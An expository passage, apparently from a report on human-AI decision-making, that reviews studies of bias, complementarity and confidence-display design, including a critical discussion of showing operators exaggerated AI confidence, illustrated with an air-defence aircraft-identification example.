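Whether human and machine biases cancel depends on their direction and on how the team combines the two judgements. If an operator overestimates threats by 10 points on a 100-point scale and an aid underestimates them by 10, the average of their scores has no bias. If both overestimate by 10, the average is 10 points too high. If the operator instead takes the aid's inflated score as fact and adds the usual overestimate to it, the result is 20 points too high.

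In the hiring experiment, people's corrections offset some of the discrimination in the scores. Anchoring could more easily add to a machine's bias. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten language models that search for documents before they answer. For nine of them, changing only the order of documents on the first page of results changed how often the model adopted an answer, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the documents in full at the start, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. An analyst who anchors on the report of a model that searches may therefore start from a conclusion that depended on the order of the search results.

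Human and machine biases can also reinforce each other, because machines learn from human judgements and people learn from machines. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" for 53%. The researchers then trained an image-recognition system on these answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets. Another 50 people then judged 300 sets, giving their own answer to each before seeing the system's. They had chosen "more sad" about 50% of the time before they saw any of the system's answers, but by the last part of the session, 61% of their first answers were "more sad".

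The system exaggerated the human bias because the human answers were inconsistent. If the training answers were random but 53% of them were "more sad", the faces would not help predict them. The best strategy would be to answer "more sad" every time and be right 53% of the time. When Glickman and Sharot trained a system on such answers, it did this. When they added the same small bias to otherwise accurate answers, the system's bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

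People who saw other people's answers instead of the system's did not become more biased. The AI label contributed to this difference. When the researchers presented the system's answers as another person's, the final share of "more sad" answers was only 55%. In a separate task with moving dots, an accurate algorithm made people's own estimates more accurate, while a biased one made them more biased. The effects were equally large, but participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

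Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but they did not train a new system on the third group's answers. They therefore showed one turn of the loop and did not establish that the bias would keep growing. They also did not test how long the bias lasted. A military could start a similar loop by training a new aid on labels from operators who had already worked with a biased one.

### The wording of a language model's advice

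Language models can also influence people through the way they explain an answer. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, use "rhetorical misalignment" for wording that leads people to worse decisions than they could reach by using the same information rationally. For example, a doctor might judge a treatment differently after reading that 30% of patients do not improve than after reading that 70% do, a difference called a framing effect. Gurney, Miller and Pynadath (2023), in *The Role of Heuristics and Biases during Complex Choices*, found that framing also affects how people work with an AI helper. Some participants trusted the helper too much and did worse as a result, particularly those whose choices the researchers had framed as losses.

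Cheng and colleagues gave questions from the US medical licensing exam to 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered, read an analysis by one of eight language models and could then change their answer. Over 939 responses, their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, and every model helped more often than it harmed. But participants replaced a right answer with a wrong one in an average of 2.8% of cases.

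Their explanations suggest how this happened. One participant correctly answered a question about a patient with earwax and good hearing, but changed the answer after reading the model's suggestion that the wax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Other participants focused on a striking phrase, which the researchers link to anchoring. The most common explanation, in 59% of classified cases, was that the AI seemed to be a reliable or expert source.

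These explanations do not prove that the wording caused the changes, since some of the models' answers were wrong. Participants who started with a right answer switched to a wrong one 10.3% of the time when the model was wrong, and 5.6% of the time when it was right. The 5.6% figure is better evidence for an effect of wording, because the model's answer supported the one that participants abandoned. But in one of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people who reconsidered their judgements without advice also changed about 4% of them.

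A clearer test would give different people the same facts in different words. Cheng and colleagues ran a version of this test with language models as the decision-makers and found that wording alone could change the models' decisions.

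## When a human-machine team outperforms its better member

An operator who classifies aircraft better with an aid than without it may still do worse than the aid alone. A team achieves complementarity only when it performs better than both the person alone and the machine alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines this in terms of loss, a measure of error, which must be lower for the team than for either member alone.

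*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls this result "human-AI synergy" and uses "human augmentation" for the weaker result that a person does better with help than alone. The medical exam experiment by Cheng and colleagues produced only augmentation. Advice from language models raised participants' accuracy to 57.5%, but the models' answers were right in 65.0% of the trials.

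Augmentation, where the team outperforms the person working alone, may be enough for an organisation that must keep a person in the decision for legal or ethical reasons. If the organisation could let the machine decide alone, accuracy justifies keeping the operator only when there is complementarity, where the team outperforms both the person and the machine.

### Settling disagreements

In the air-defence example with independent errors, the operator and the aid are both right about 72 of 100 aircraft. The aid is right in 18 of their 26 disagreements and the operator in 8. If the team keeps every label on which they agree, its accuracy depends on how it settles the rest:

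correct labels = 72 + disagreements settled correctly

The team must settle more than 18 of the 26 disagreements correctly (about 69%) to beat the aid, and more than 8 (about 31%) to beat the operator. Between these two figures, the team does better than the operator alone but worse than the aid alone. For example, a team that labels 87 aircraft correctly has settled 58% of its disagreements correctly.

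Trusting the aid part of the time does not solve the problem. Suppose the operator follows it in a fixed share *p* of the disagreements, chosen at random. The expected number of correct labels is then:

72 + 18*p* + 8(1 − *p*) = 80 + 10*p*

This rises steadily to a maximum of 90, when the operator always follows the aid. To do better, the operator needs some evidence about which disagreements the aid got wrong. The identification signal in the earlier calculation provided such evidence, and the team used it to settle 22 of the 26 disagreements correctly and reach 94.

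The task becomes harder if the operator and the aid tend to make mistakes on the same aircraft, perhaps because bad weather obscures both the radar picture and the view. In the table, their separate accuracies stay at 80% and 90%, and only the overlap between their errors changes.

| Per 100 aircraft | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 77 | 80 |
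| Only the aid right | 18 | 13 | 10 |
| Only the operator right | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Share of disagreements to settle correctly to beat the aid | over 69% | over 81% | impossible |
| Accuracy with every disagreement settled correctly | 98% | 93% | 90% |

When the operator and the aid share some errors, the operator can correct only three of the aid's ten mistakes, and must find them among 16 disagreements. The two also disagree less often, which might look reassuring but results from the errors they share.

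### Average results

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the experiments' 370 comparisons as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. On average, teams scored 0.64 higher than people alone but 0.23 lower than whichever partner was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 lower).

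The result depended on the task. When people chose among fixed options, as in most of the experiments, teams scored 0.27 below the better partner. When people created something, such as a text or an image, teams scored 0.19 above it. This gain rests on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often needs both ideas, which people may supply better, and routine detail, which AI can fill in. In the decision tasks, by contrast, the person and the AI usually each made the whole decision, and the person then picked the final answer.

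Which partner was stronger mattered even more. Teams scored 0.46 above the human when the human was the better partner, and 0.54 below the AI when the AI was better. One study in the review used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%.

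If errors were independent and people always chose one of the two answers, these participants settled roughly 60% of disagreements correctly for the hotel reviews, where they needed 69% to beat the AI, and about 86% for the birds, where they needed only 61%.

Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. The bird figures fit this, but part of the pattern follows from the definition of complementarity. If the person is the better partner, any net benefit from the advice makes the team better than both. If the AI is better, the person can benefit much more and the team can still fall short of the AI. Teams with a stronger AI improved on the person alone by 0.74, more than teams with a stronger human did.

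Doctors can leave much of a model's potential benefit unused. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, against 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 92%.

Most of the systems in the 2024 review were older than today's language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) set up AI agents to find and analyse experiments that used generative AI and to keep updating the results. By October 2026 the agents had extracted 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better partner, by 0.35.

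The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most experiments did not test the AI alone and so could not have detected complementarity. Leaving out unusual experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand and included only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to lag behind the newest models. Still, the new review shares almost no experiments with the old one, so their agreement is good evidence that better AI has not by itself produced better teams.

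Teams in the 2026 review did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Those experiments may also have differed in other ways, so dividing the work may not have caused the improvement. Teams can also outperform their better member without dividing the work. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order after seeing recommendations that a language model had based on a conventional algorithm. They scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives: people using the algorithm without the language model, and the language model using it without people.

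### The ideal chooser

A team may fall short because people used good advice badly or because combining the two partners offered little benefit. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these explanations by calculating how well a hypothetical ideal chooser would do. The chooser sees the case, the person's own answer and the machine's answer. It knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information and picks the one with the higher expected score, so nobody choosing between the same two answers with the same information can do better on average.

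The ideal chooser does not know the correct answer, so its score can be well below that of a team that settles every disagreement correctly. In the aircraft example with independent errors, an ideal chooser that sees only the two labels always follows the aid and scores 90. If it also sees the identification signal, it scores 94, so an operator with the signal can add at most four points to the aid's score. Reaching 98, the score of a team that settles every disagreement correctly, would require more evidence.

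Guo and colleagues then divide a team's shortfall into two losses. Reliance loss comes from following the machine too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Two operators could both score 90 although they can see the signal. One always follows the aid, so the whole shortfall is reliance loss. The other overrides the aid in eight disagreements, exactly as often as the ideal chooser, but is right in only four of them, so the whole shortfall is discrimination loss. A warning about automation bias would not help the second operator, who already has the right overall level of trust but needs a better way to tell when the aid is wrong.

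When Guo and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews, the ideal chooser scored barely higher than the AI alone, so the experiment had almost no chance of showing complementarity, however well its participants behaved. In another experiment, on logic questions from a law school admission test, teams had outperformed both the people and the AI working alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. The original researchers suspected that people trusted the AI too much when it explained its answers. People did follow it too often, but this accounted for little of the loss, which came mostly from following it on the wrong questions.

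These bounds are estimates. Every hotel review is different, so a program that calculates the ideal choice can memorise the right answer for each one, which makes the bound too high. Guo and colleagues confirmed their conclusions with a second method that groups similar cases together. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed the data on the logic questions and could not confirm that the teams' advantage would carry over to other questions of that type.

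### Tests with recent models

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested people and recent language models on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three online workers, voting without help, were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. Only the people were right on 12.7% of the questions, and only the model was right on 15.5%. A team that always chose the correct answer in those cases would have been right 78.0% of the time.

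People's errors had a correlation of 0.41 with the models' errors, close to the correlation in the middle column of the table above. The errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.60. A perfect chooser would therefore gain more from pairing either model with people than from pairing the two models, even though the people were slightly less accurate. The researchers picked questions that models often get wrong, so the possible gain is probably larger than in most work.

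None of the methods tested captured much of the potential gain. One method gave software the confidence ratings of both partners and let it choose between their answers. Across 260 combinations of tasks, models and settings, even the best choosing rule for each combination averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better partner. When people were shown three possible answers from Sonnet, the groups' accuracy on questions that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The comparison does not prove that the help caused the fall, but anchoring on the model's answers would have this effect.

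*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a larger gap in accuracy between the partners. GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and groups of people 49.9%. Combining their answers by confidence raised accuracy to 69.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The model was about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence could not be used to decide when to ask a person.

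A team can use an AI's confidence, when it is informative, to decide which cases to give to people. In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI system checked 1,918 factual statements written by a language model. The AI was right about 87.7% of them and groups of people about 80.6%. But on the 280 statements where the AI was least confident, its accuracy dropped to 60.5%, while people managed 71.3%. Giving those statements to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% when people could also see evidence the AI had found, without its verdict. This benefit disappeared as the checkers gained practice, so a division of work that succeeds at first may need revision.

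These methods all choose between two finished answers, or help a person choose, but a conversation can also produce an answer that neither partner would have given alone. Riedl and Weidmann studied 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two older models. Alone, people were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 percentage points and working with Llama raised it by about 16, so each team was more accurate than either of its members. People improved even on questions that the model could not solve alone.

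By contrast, Riedl and Weidmann found that in experiments with one-way advice, teams did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong. Conversation may therefore be a better way to help a team outperform its better member. However, it also gives the model several attempts at a question, so some of the gain may come from those attempts rather than from the person's knowledge. Conversation also takes time, which an air-defence operator may not have.

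### What the person still adds

The more accurate the machine is, the less a person can improve on it. Suppose the aid's accuracy rises to 98% while the operator's stays at 80%, with independent errors. The operator alone is right on 1.6 aircraft in 100, and the aid alone on 19.6. To beat the aid, the team must settle more than 92% of its disagreements correctly, and it can gain at most 1.6 percentage points. The full gain would still prevent 160 errors in 10,000 aircraft, but most operators who try to catch those errors will probably introduce more than they remove.

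*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) discusses the work of Charvi Rastogi and colleagues, who advise designers to identify a concrete source of complementarity before combining a person with a machine. One source is information that the machine lacks. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), Guo and colleagues measured how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from each partner's judgements. Radiologists' reports on chest X-rays contained useful information that five AI models had missed, and the models' predictions also added information that was not in the reports.

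A team may fail to use such information. In a second analysis, of people trying to spot deepfake videos, an AI system's predictions captured about 65% of the available information and people's own judgements about 15%. The judgements of people who had seen the AI's predictions captured only about 30%.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. According to the working-paper version, the other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Some people can evidently improve on an algorithm's decisions, but letting everyone override it also allows the rest to introduce errors.

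An operator's knowledge of context can help when something has changed since the machine's designers collected their data. The operator may know that a ceasefire began an hour ago or that an airline has just opened a new route. This improves accuracy only if the operator sees how the news bears on a particular aircraft. Designers can test how much this knowledge helps by giving the machine the same information. If the team's advantage then disappears, a better data feed could replace that part of the operator's job. Operators may also have knowledge that is harder to write down. Xu and colleagues found that people noticed sabotage by AI agents when it resembled everyday fraud, while the model noticed sabotage hidden in routine operations. People were still less accurate than the model overall.

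How much each error matters depends on people's values. Suppose one team makes ten errors in 100 aircraft and another makes six, but the first labels only one friendly aircraft hostile while the second does so four times. If we count such an error as ten times as bad as missing a hostile aircraft, the first team's errors add up to 19 and the second team's to 42, so the less accurate team is better. People have to choose these weights, but a machine can then apply them, and the ideal chooser's score can include them. The need for human values is therefore a reason to involve people in setting the standard, but it does not show that an operator who overrides individual labels will meet that standard more often.

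Researchers cannot test whether a human-machine team outperforms its better member on decisions that have no agreed standard of correctness, such as whether to approve a strike that may kill civilians. The argument for leaving such a decision to a person must rest on something other than accuracy, such as the need for someone to be accountable for it.

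## What it means to accommodate a bias

An organisation that keeps a person in a decision, whether for accuracy or accountability, also keeps that person's biases. Designing the joint decision around a bias counts as accommodation only if the person still makes the decision and is free to choose either way, and if the design works without changing how the person thinks. The design must also serve the purpose of the decision, such as identifying aircraft correctly, rather than some other interest of the designer.

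### Debiasing, automation and exploitation

Accommodation changes a person's surroundings, so the error should return when the old surroundings do. For example, a driver who compares cars well in gallons per 100 miles will probably misjudge the next advertisement that gives miles per gallon. Debiasing changes the person, so the improvement should last when that person moves to an ordinary screen.

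Some designs both accommodate a bias and debias the operator. Suppose operators must type one reason why the aid might be wrong before they accept its label. At first this is accommodation, because they would not look for a reason without the rule. After a year, some of them may look for one out of habit, and the rule will have debiased them. Van Rooy (2024), in *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance*, recommends that systems support quick, intuitive decisions in routine work and encourage slow, analytical thinking in complex cases. Encouraging slow thinking is still accommodation if people stop thinking slowly when the prompt is removed.

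Automation removes the person's influence on the decision. Accommodating a bias becomes hard to distinguish from automation when a person keeps the final say but has nothing to add. In *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025), loan specialists approved or rejected applications with an AI system's help. Their own reading of an application added no useful information to the AI's score, so an ideal specialist would have relied on the score alone. A better display could raise accuracy only by bringing the specialists' decisions closer to the AI's. They could still go against its advice, but the design worked by making them do so less often when that advice was better than their own judgment.

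An organisation can also automate some decisions and leave the rest to people. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied this in online fact-checking, where people and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether statements were true. They predicted 75.1% accuracy if the AI alone decided the statements it was confident about and people decided the others with its help, compared with 73.5% if people decided everything with the AI's help and 73.3% if the AI decided everything. They estimate that the best arrangement with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol would still give people a substantial but much smaller share of the statements. It would be negligibly more accurate than full automation.

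Exploiting a person's bias means using it for someone else's ends. *BIASeD* (Gulati, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) gives casinos, addictive apps and election campaigns on social media as examples. A borderline case is a software company whose contract depends on how often officers accept its recommendations. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that showing the AI's exact probability is the best way to get correct answers, while showing only which answer it favours is the best way to get people to follow it. A company that measures acceptance could therefore believe it was helping officers while choosing a display that made them less accurate.

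### Designing for the actual response

Engineers usually make a machine's output as accurate as they can and leave people to use it. Accommodation requires them to consider what people will do with the output. Let *e* be the operator's own evidence, *s* the aid's result, and *d* a rule that fixes what the screen shows for each result. The designer's problem is then:

choose *d* to maximise E[*U*(*r*(*e*, *d*(*s*)), *ω*)]

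Here *r* is the decision a real operator makes after seeing the screen, *ω* is the aircraft's true state, and *U* is the value of that decision in that state. E is the average over the cases the operator is likely to meet. The designer predicts how operators will respond to each possible display and picks the display with the best average outcome.

Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that an operator who combines all the evidence correctly does best with the aid's full result. Operators who combine it incorrectly may do better with a vaguer display, or even a false one. The formula doesn't require the display to be true, so a designer who cares about honesty must add the constraint that it state nothing false.

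The formula depends on predicting *r*, which is part of what Gulati and colleagues propose in BIASeD. They argue that AI systems should "model, understand and possibly replicate" human cognitive biases, and they select 20 for designers to consider, including anchoring and base-rate neglect. For example, a system might recognise that a number is likely to anchor someone and present the information differently. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments.

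A designer can model a bias without replicating it, for example by predicting that operators will neglect base rates and building an aid that uses them correctly. Talboy and Fuller's objection to putting human heuristics into algorithms therefore applies only to replication. Some of the BIASeD suggestions come close to exploitation. For example, Gulati and colleagues ask whether designers could use the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality spreads to others, to make systems easier to trust. A pleasant voice might raise trust in a system regardless of the system's accuracy.

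### A worked example in log-odds

A designer can sometimes compensate for a bias by changing a single number on the screen. The calculation is easiest with odds. A probability of 90% means odds of 9:1, because the event happens nine times for every time it does not. If the odds start even and two pieces of evidence are independent, the combined odds are the product of the odds that each piece gives. Log-odds are the logarithms of odds, so they can be added instead of multiplied. They are zero at a probability of 50%, positive above it and negative below it.

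Suppose that an approaching aircraft was equally likely to be hostile or friendly before anyone looked at it. The operator's own evidence gives an 18% chance that it is hostile, which is odds of 2:9. The aid's independent evidence gives 90%, or 9:1. In natural logarithms, the correct combination is:

−1.504 + 2.197 = 0.693

This corresponds to odds of 2:1, or 67%. An operator who gives the aid half its due weight adds only half of its log-odds:

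−1.504 + ½ × 2.197 = −0.405

This corresponds to odds of 2:3, or 40%, so the operator labels the aircraft friendly although it is probably hostile. The designer can compensate by doubling the aid's log-odds on the screen, from 2.197 to 4.394. That means displaying odds of 81:1, or 98.8%, instead of 90%:

−1.504 + ½ × 4.394 = 0.693

The operator now reaches the correct 67% from a false number, 98.8%. About ten of every 100 aircraft that the aid rates at 90% are friendly, but someone who took 98.8% literally would expect about one.

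The calculation assumes that the operator and the aid have separate evidence. If both relied on the same blurred radar return, adding their log-odds would count it twice, and giving the aid less weight could be right. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study correlation neglect, the bias of treating an AI's advice as independent of what one already knows when it is not. Exaggerating the aid's confidence could make the error worse for an operator with this bias.

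### Tests of altered confidence

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this kind of alteration. Participants answered 32 two-choice questions on one of four tasks: dating a painting, recognising a city from a photograph, detecting sarcasm or guessing someone's income level from census data. They marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw advice on the same scale and could then move their marker. The "AI" advice was really the average answer of earlier participants.

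People changed their response about half the time. From these data, the researchers trained a model to predict whether a person would react to advice and by how much. They then used the model to find the alteration that should produce the best final answers. If *A* is the log-odds of the original advice, the altered log-odds are:

sign(*A*) × (*α*|*A*| + *β*)

*α* scales the confidence shown with the advice, and *β* sets a minimum for it. Neither changes the recommended answer. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0 the advice stays the same, and with *β* = 1 the confidence shown is always above 73%. The aircraft display that turns 90% into 98.8% uses *α* = 2 and *β* = 0.

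The fitted rule made the advice more confident. In a new experiment with 50 Americans for each task, Vodrahalli and colleagues gave some participants the original advice and others the more confident version. The more confident version increased accuracy and confidence in the right answer on nearly all the tasks. Among British participants, it raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

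These gains partly reflect how accurate the advice was. It was right about 90% of the time for paintings and 87% for cities, while people alone were right 64% and 71% of the time, so almost anything that made people follow it more would have helped. The researchers had also told participants that the advice was about 80% accurate, which understated its accuracy on these two tasks. In their simulations, the benefit of altering the advice fell from 3.1 percentage points when the advice was 85% accurate to 0.7 when it was 75% accurate.

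Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, found that an AI's advice helped people less when its displayed confidence was inaccurate. Their participants also recognised cities from photographs, with an AI that was right 70% of the time. It displayed an average confidence of 70% to one group, 80% to another and 60% to a third. Its advice improved accuracy by 11.9 points when the displayed confidence was accurate, but by only 7.2 points when the AI was overconfident and 6.5 when it was underconfident. Overconfidence raised the rate at which people adopted wrong advice from 28% to 41%.

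The two results are compatible. Li and colleagues used a less accurate AI and chose the size of the distortion in advance, while Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted theirs to people's behaviour. Exaggerated confidence makes both good and bad advice more persuasive, so it helps only when people are ignoring a lot of good advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues write that their method is not suitable for practical use.

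### True advice with less detail

A person can also make better decisions when shown less of the true information. Suppose the operator's own evidence again gives an 18% chance that each of several aircraft is hostile, and the aid rates half of them at 90% and half at 99%. Combining the two sources correctly gives 67% for the first group and 96% for the second, so both are probably hostile. An operator who gives the aid half its due weight gets 40% and 69%, and calls the first group friendly. If the screen shows only "at least 90%" for every aircraft, the operator cannot tell the groups apart. The average of 40% and 69% is about 54%, so the operator calls them all hostile, as an ideal reasoner would.

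Dreyfuss and Hoong call this approach calibrated coarsening. They tested it with 149 American loan specialists, who averaged 12 years of experience, using real applications whose outcomes were known. The specialists saw no AI score, the exact score, or only whether the score was above a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, they were 4 percentage points more accurate and about 7% faster than with the exact score, and 6 points more accurate than without AI. Thresholds of 30% and 70% gave worse results, so simplifying the display was not enough.

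In the fact-checking experiment, by contrast, Agarwal and colleagues found no distinguishable difference in accuracy between showing the AI's exact probability and showing a "stoplight" with only three possible values. One likely reason is that the fact-checkers could search the web and find evidence the AI lacked. People with their own evidence may need the exact probability to judge whether their evidence outweighs the AI's.

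### When people learn or differ

An altered display works only while people keep misreading it in the same way. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested how quickly people adjust. Its 200 participants saw an AI's confidence in its answer to a visual puzzle, judged whether the answer was right, and immediately learned whether they had judged correctly. Participants with an overconfident AI judged correctly 55% of the time in the first ten of 50 trials and 87% of the time in the last ten.

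Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula that also uses log-odds:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = *b* + *w* × log-odds of displayed confidence

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly they react to its confidence. In the overconfident group, *b* fell from 0.62 to −1.9, so a displayed confidence of 50% suggested a 65% chance that the AI was right at the start and a 13% chance at the end.

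An operator at the aircraft screen might learn that a displayed 98.8% really means 90%, give the 90% half its due weight, and end up at 40% again. The designer would then have to display 99.98% to restore the correct answer, until the operator learned to discount that too.

People learn this quickly only if they get feedback. Li and Steyvers gave feedback after every trial and chose confidence levels that made the AI's right and wrong answers easy to tell apart. Air-defence crews may wait a long time to learn whether a label was right. An exaggerated display might therefore keep working longer there, but the lack of feedback would also hide the errors it caused. If good feedback is available, it may be better to show accurate confidence and let people learn to use it.

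People also differ from the start. The following table shows what three operators conclude about the same aircraft, for which the correct answer is 67%:

| Weight the operator gives the aid | Conclusion when the screen shows 90% | Conclusion when the screen shows 98.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Half its due weight | 40% | 67% |
| Its due weight | 67% | 95% |
| One and a half times its due weight | 86% | 99% |

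The altered display corrects the first operator and misleads the other two. If the rules allowed a crew to fire at anything more than 90% likely to be hostile, the second operator would fire at an aircraft with a one in three chance of being friendly.

A designer could give each operator a different display. Dreyfuss and Hoong used specialists' past decisions to predict the best threshold for each person. From a statistical model, they estimate that about 45% of the specialists should have a threshold other than 50%, and that personal thresholds would raise average accuracy by another 2.5 percentage points. Teamwork would be harder, however, if two operators sitting side by side saw different figures for the same aircraft.

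### How much the designer must know

Predicting an operator's answer on one aircraft is easier than knowing why the operator gives it. Agarwal and colleagues found that people made too little use of the AI's advice almost entirely because they were overconfident in their own evidence, not because they underrated the AI. Suppose an operator doubles the log-odds of their own evidence but gives the aid its due weight. On the aircraft in the example, this operator reaches 31%, and a display of 97.6% would bring them to the correct 67%. But if the operator's own evidence is neutral, its log-odds are zero and doubling them changes nothing. The operator then interprets an accurate 90% correctly, and any exaggeration causes an error. An operator who underrates the aid would need the exaggerated display in both cases.

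The way researchers study an aid may also affect how people respond to it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge's decisions about different cases as dependent on each other, because exposure to the aid and trust in it carry over from one case to another. A response measured in a short trial may therefore change when the judge uses the aid every day.

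Designers can avoid part of this problem by measuring what people do, without working out which biases are responsible. Agarwal and colleagues first measured how often people classified a statement correctly at each level of AI confidence. From these results they predicted the accuracy of five designs, and in a second experiment every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy. But both experiments used similar people and the same task, so a military would have to repeat the measurements with its own crews under realistic conditions.

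Accommodation may also entrench a bias. An operator whose screen compensates for an error has no reason to stop making it, and will make it again on a screen without the correction. People accept that glasses don't cure short sight because they can wear them all day, but operators who change posts or must work when the system fails won't always have the correction.

Designs that only choose which true information to show carry the same risk. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) considers an algorithm that chooses which information a person should use, such as the parts of a defendant's record a judge should examine before deciding on bail. The algorithm must balance how informative an item is against the judge's ability to interpret it correctly. If it always leaves out the items the judge misreads, the judge may never learn to read them.

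An altered display can also have side effects. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence in their own answers drifts towards the confidence an AI displays. This helps underconfident people who see a more confident AI, but it could make others overconfident. An operator who spends months looking at exaggerated figures may therefore become too sure of judgements made without the aid.

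### Deception, disclosure and consent

Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their altered advice can mislead the user. In the aircraft example, it gives the operator a more accurate belief about the aircraft, 67% instead of 40%, but a false belief about the aid. If the operator then reports the false figure of "98.8%" to a commander who weighs the aid's advice correctly, the commander will be far too confident.

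Telling operators about the alteration removes the deception, but it may also remove the benefit. An operator who knows the exact rule can convert 98.8% back to 90% and then underweight it as before. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback during practice. The share who recognised overconfidence rose from 26% to 74%. These participants followed wrong advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often, and their final results did not improve significantly.

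Operators could instead agree in advance to an altered display, much as some people set their watches five minutes fast. Many might accept a simpler display. When Dreyfuss and Hoong let specialists choose, more than half preferred a yes-or-no signal or no AI to the exact score. Those who chose the yes-or-no signal were willing to give up more than a third of their bonus for each case to get it. But accepting less detail is different from accepting false figures. A soldier under orders may also have little freedom to refuse, and an operator cannot consent on behalf of the passengers in an aircraft.

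Changing the format without stating anything false avoids much of this difficulty. In the model that Dreyfuss and Hoong use, the designer announces the rule in advance, so the method does not depend on keeping anyone ignorant. This suggests testing whether a design would still work if the operator knew exactly how it worked. Reporting "at least 90%" can pass this test, while reporting an exaggerated 98.8% probably fails it.

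Truthful displays can manipulate people. A lender that wanted to make more loans could show officers whether each applicant's chance of repaying was above 30%. Every message would be true, but in the experiment a 30% threshold led to less accurate decisions than a 50% threshold. The designer's aim therefore needs as much scrutiny as the display's wording.

Withholding detail also hurts operators who would use it well. Suppose an operator who weighs evidence correctly has seen strong signs that an aircraft is civilian, and puts the chance that it is hostile at 5%. A rating of 90% from the aid would raise this to 32%, and 99% would raise it to 84%. The operator should call the aircraft friendly in the first case and hostile in the second, but "at least 90%" hides the difference. A button that revealed the exact rating would help this operator, but colleagues who also pressed it might make the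 original error again.

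## Design techniques that work with human heuristics

A designer can also keep the aid's figures and change when they appear, how long the operator has to consider them, or what appears beside them. Most of these techniques aim to stop operators from accepting wrong advice, so a fair test also has to measure whether operators reject correct advice more often.

### Judging before seeing the advice

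Anchoring keeps an operator's judgement close to the first label they see. In one design, that first label is the operator's own. The operator examines the aircraft and enters a label, then sees the aid's label and can change the answer. This also gives the organisation a record of whether the advice changed the decision.

The veterinary radiologists described earlier adopted fewer of an AI system's mistakes when they worked in this order, but also fewer of its correct findings. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports that trainee teachers were less easily misled by bad recommendations if they had first judged a scenario themselves.

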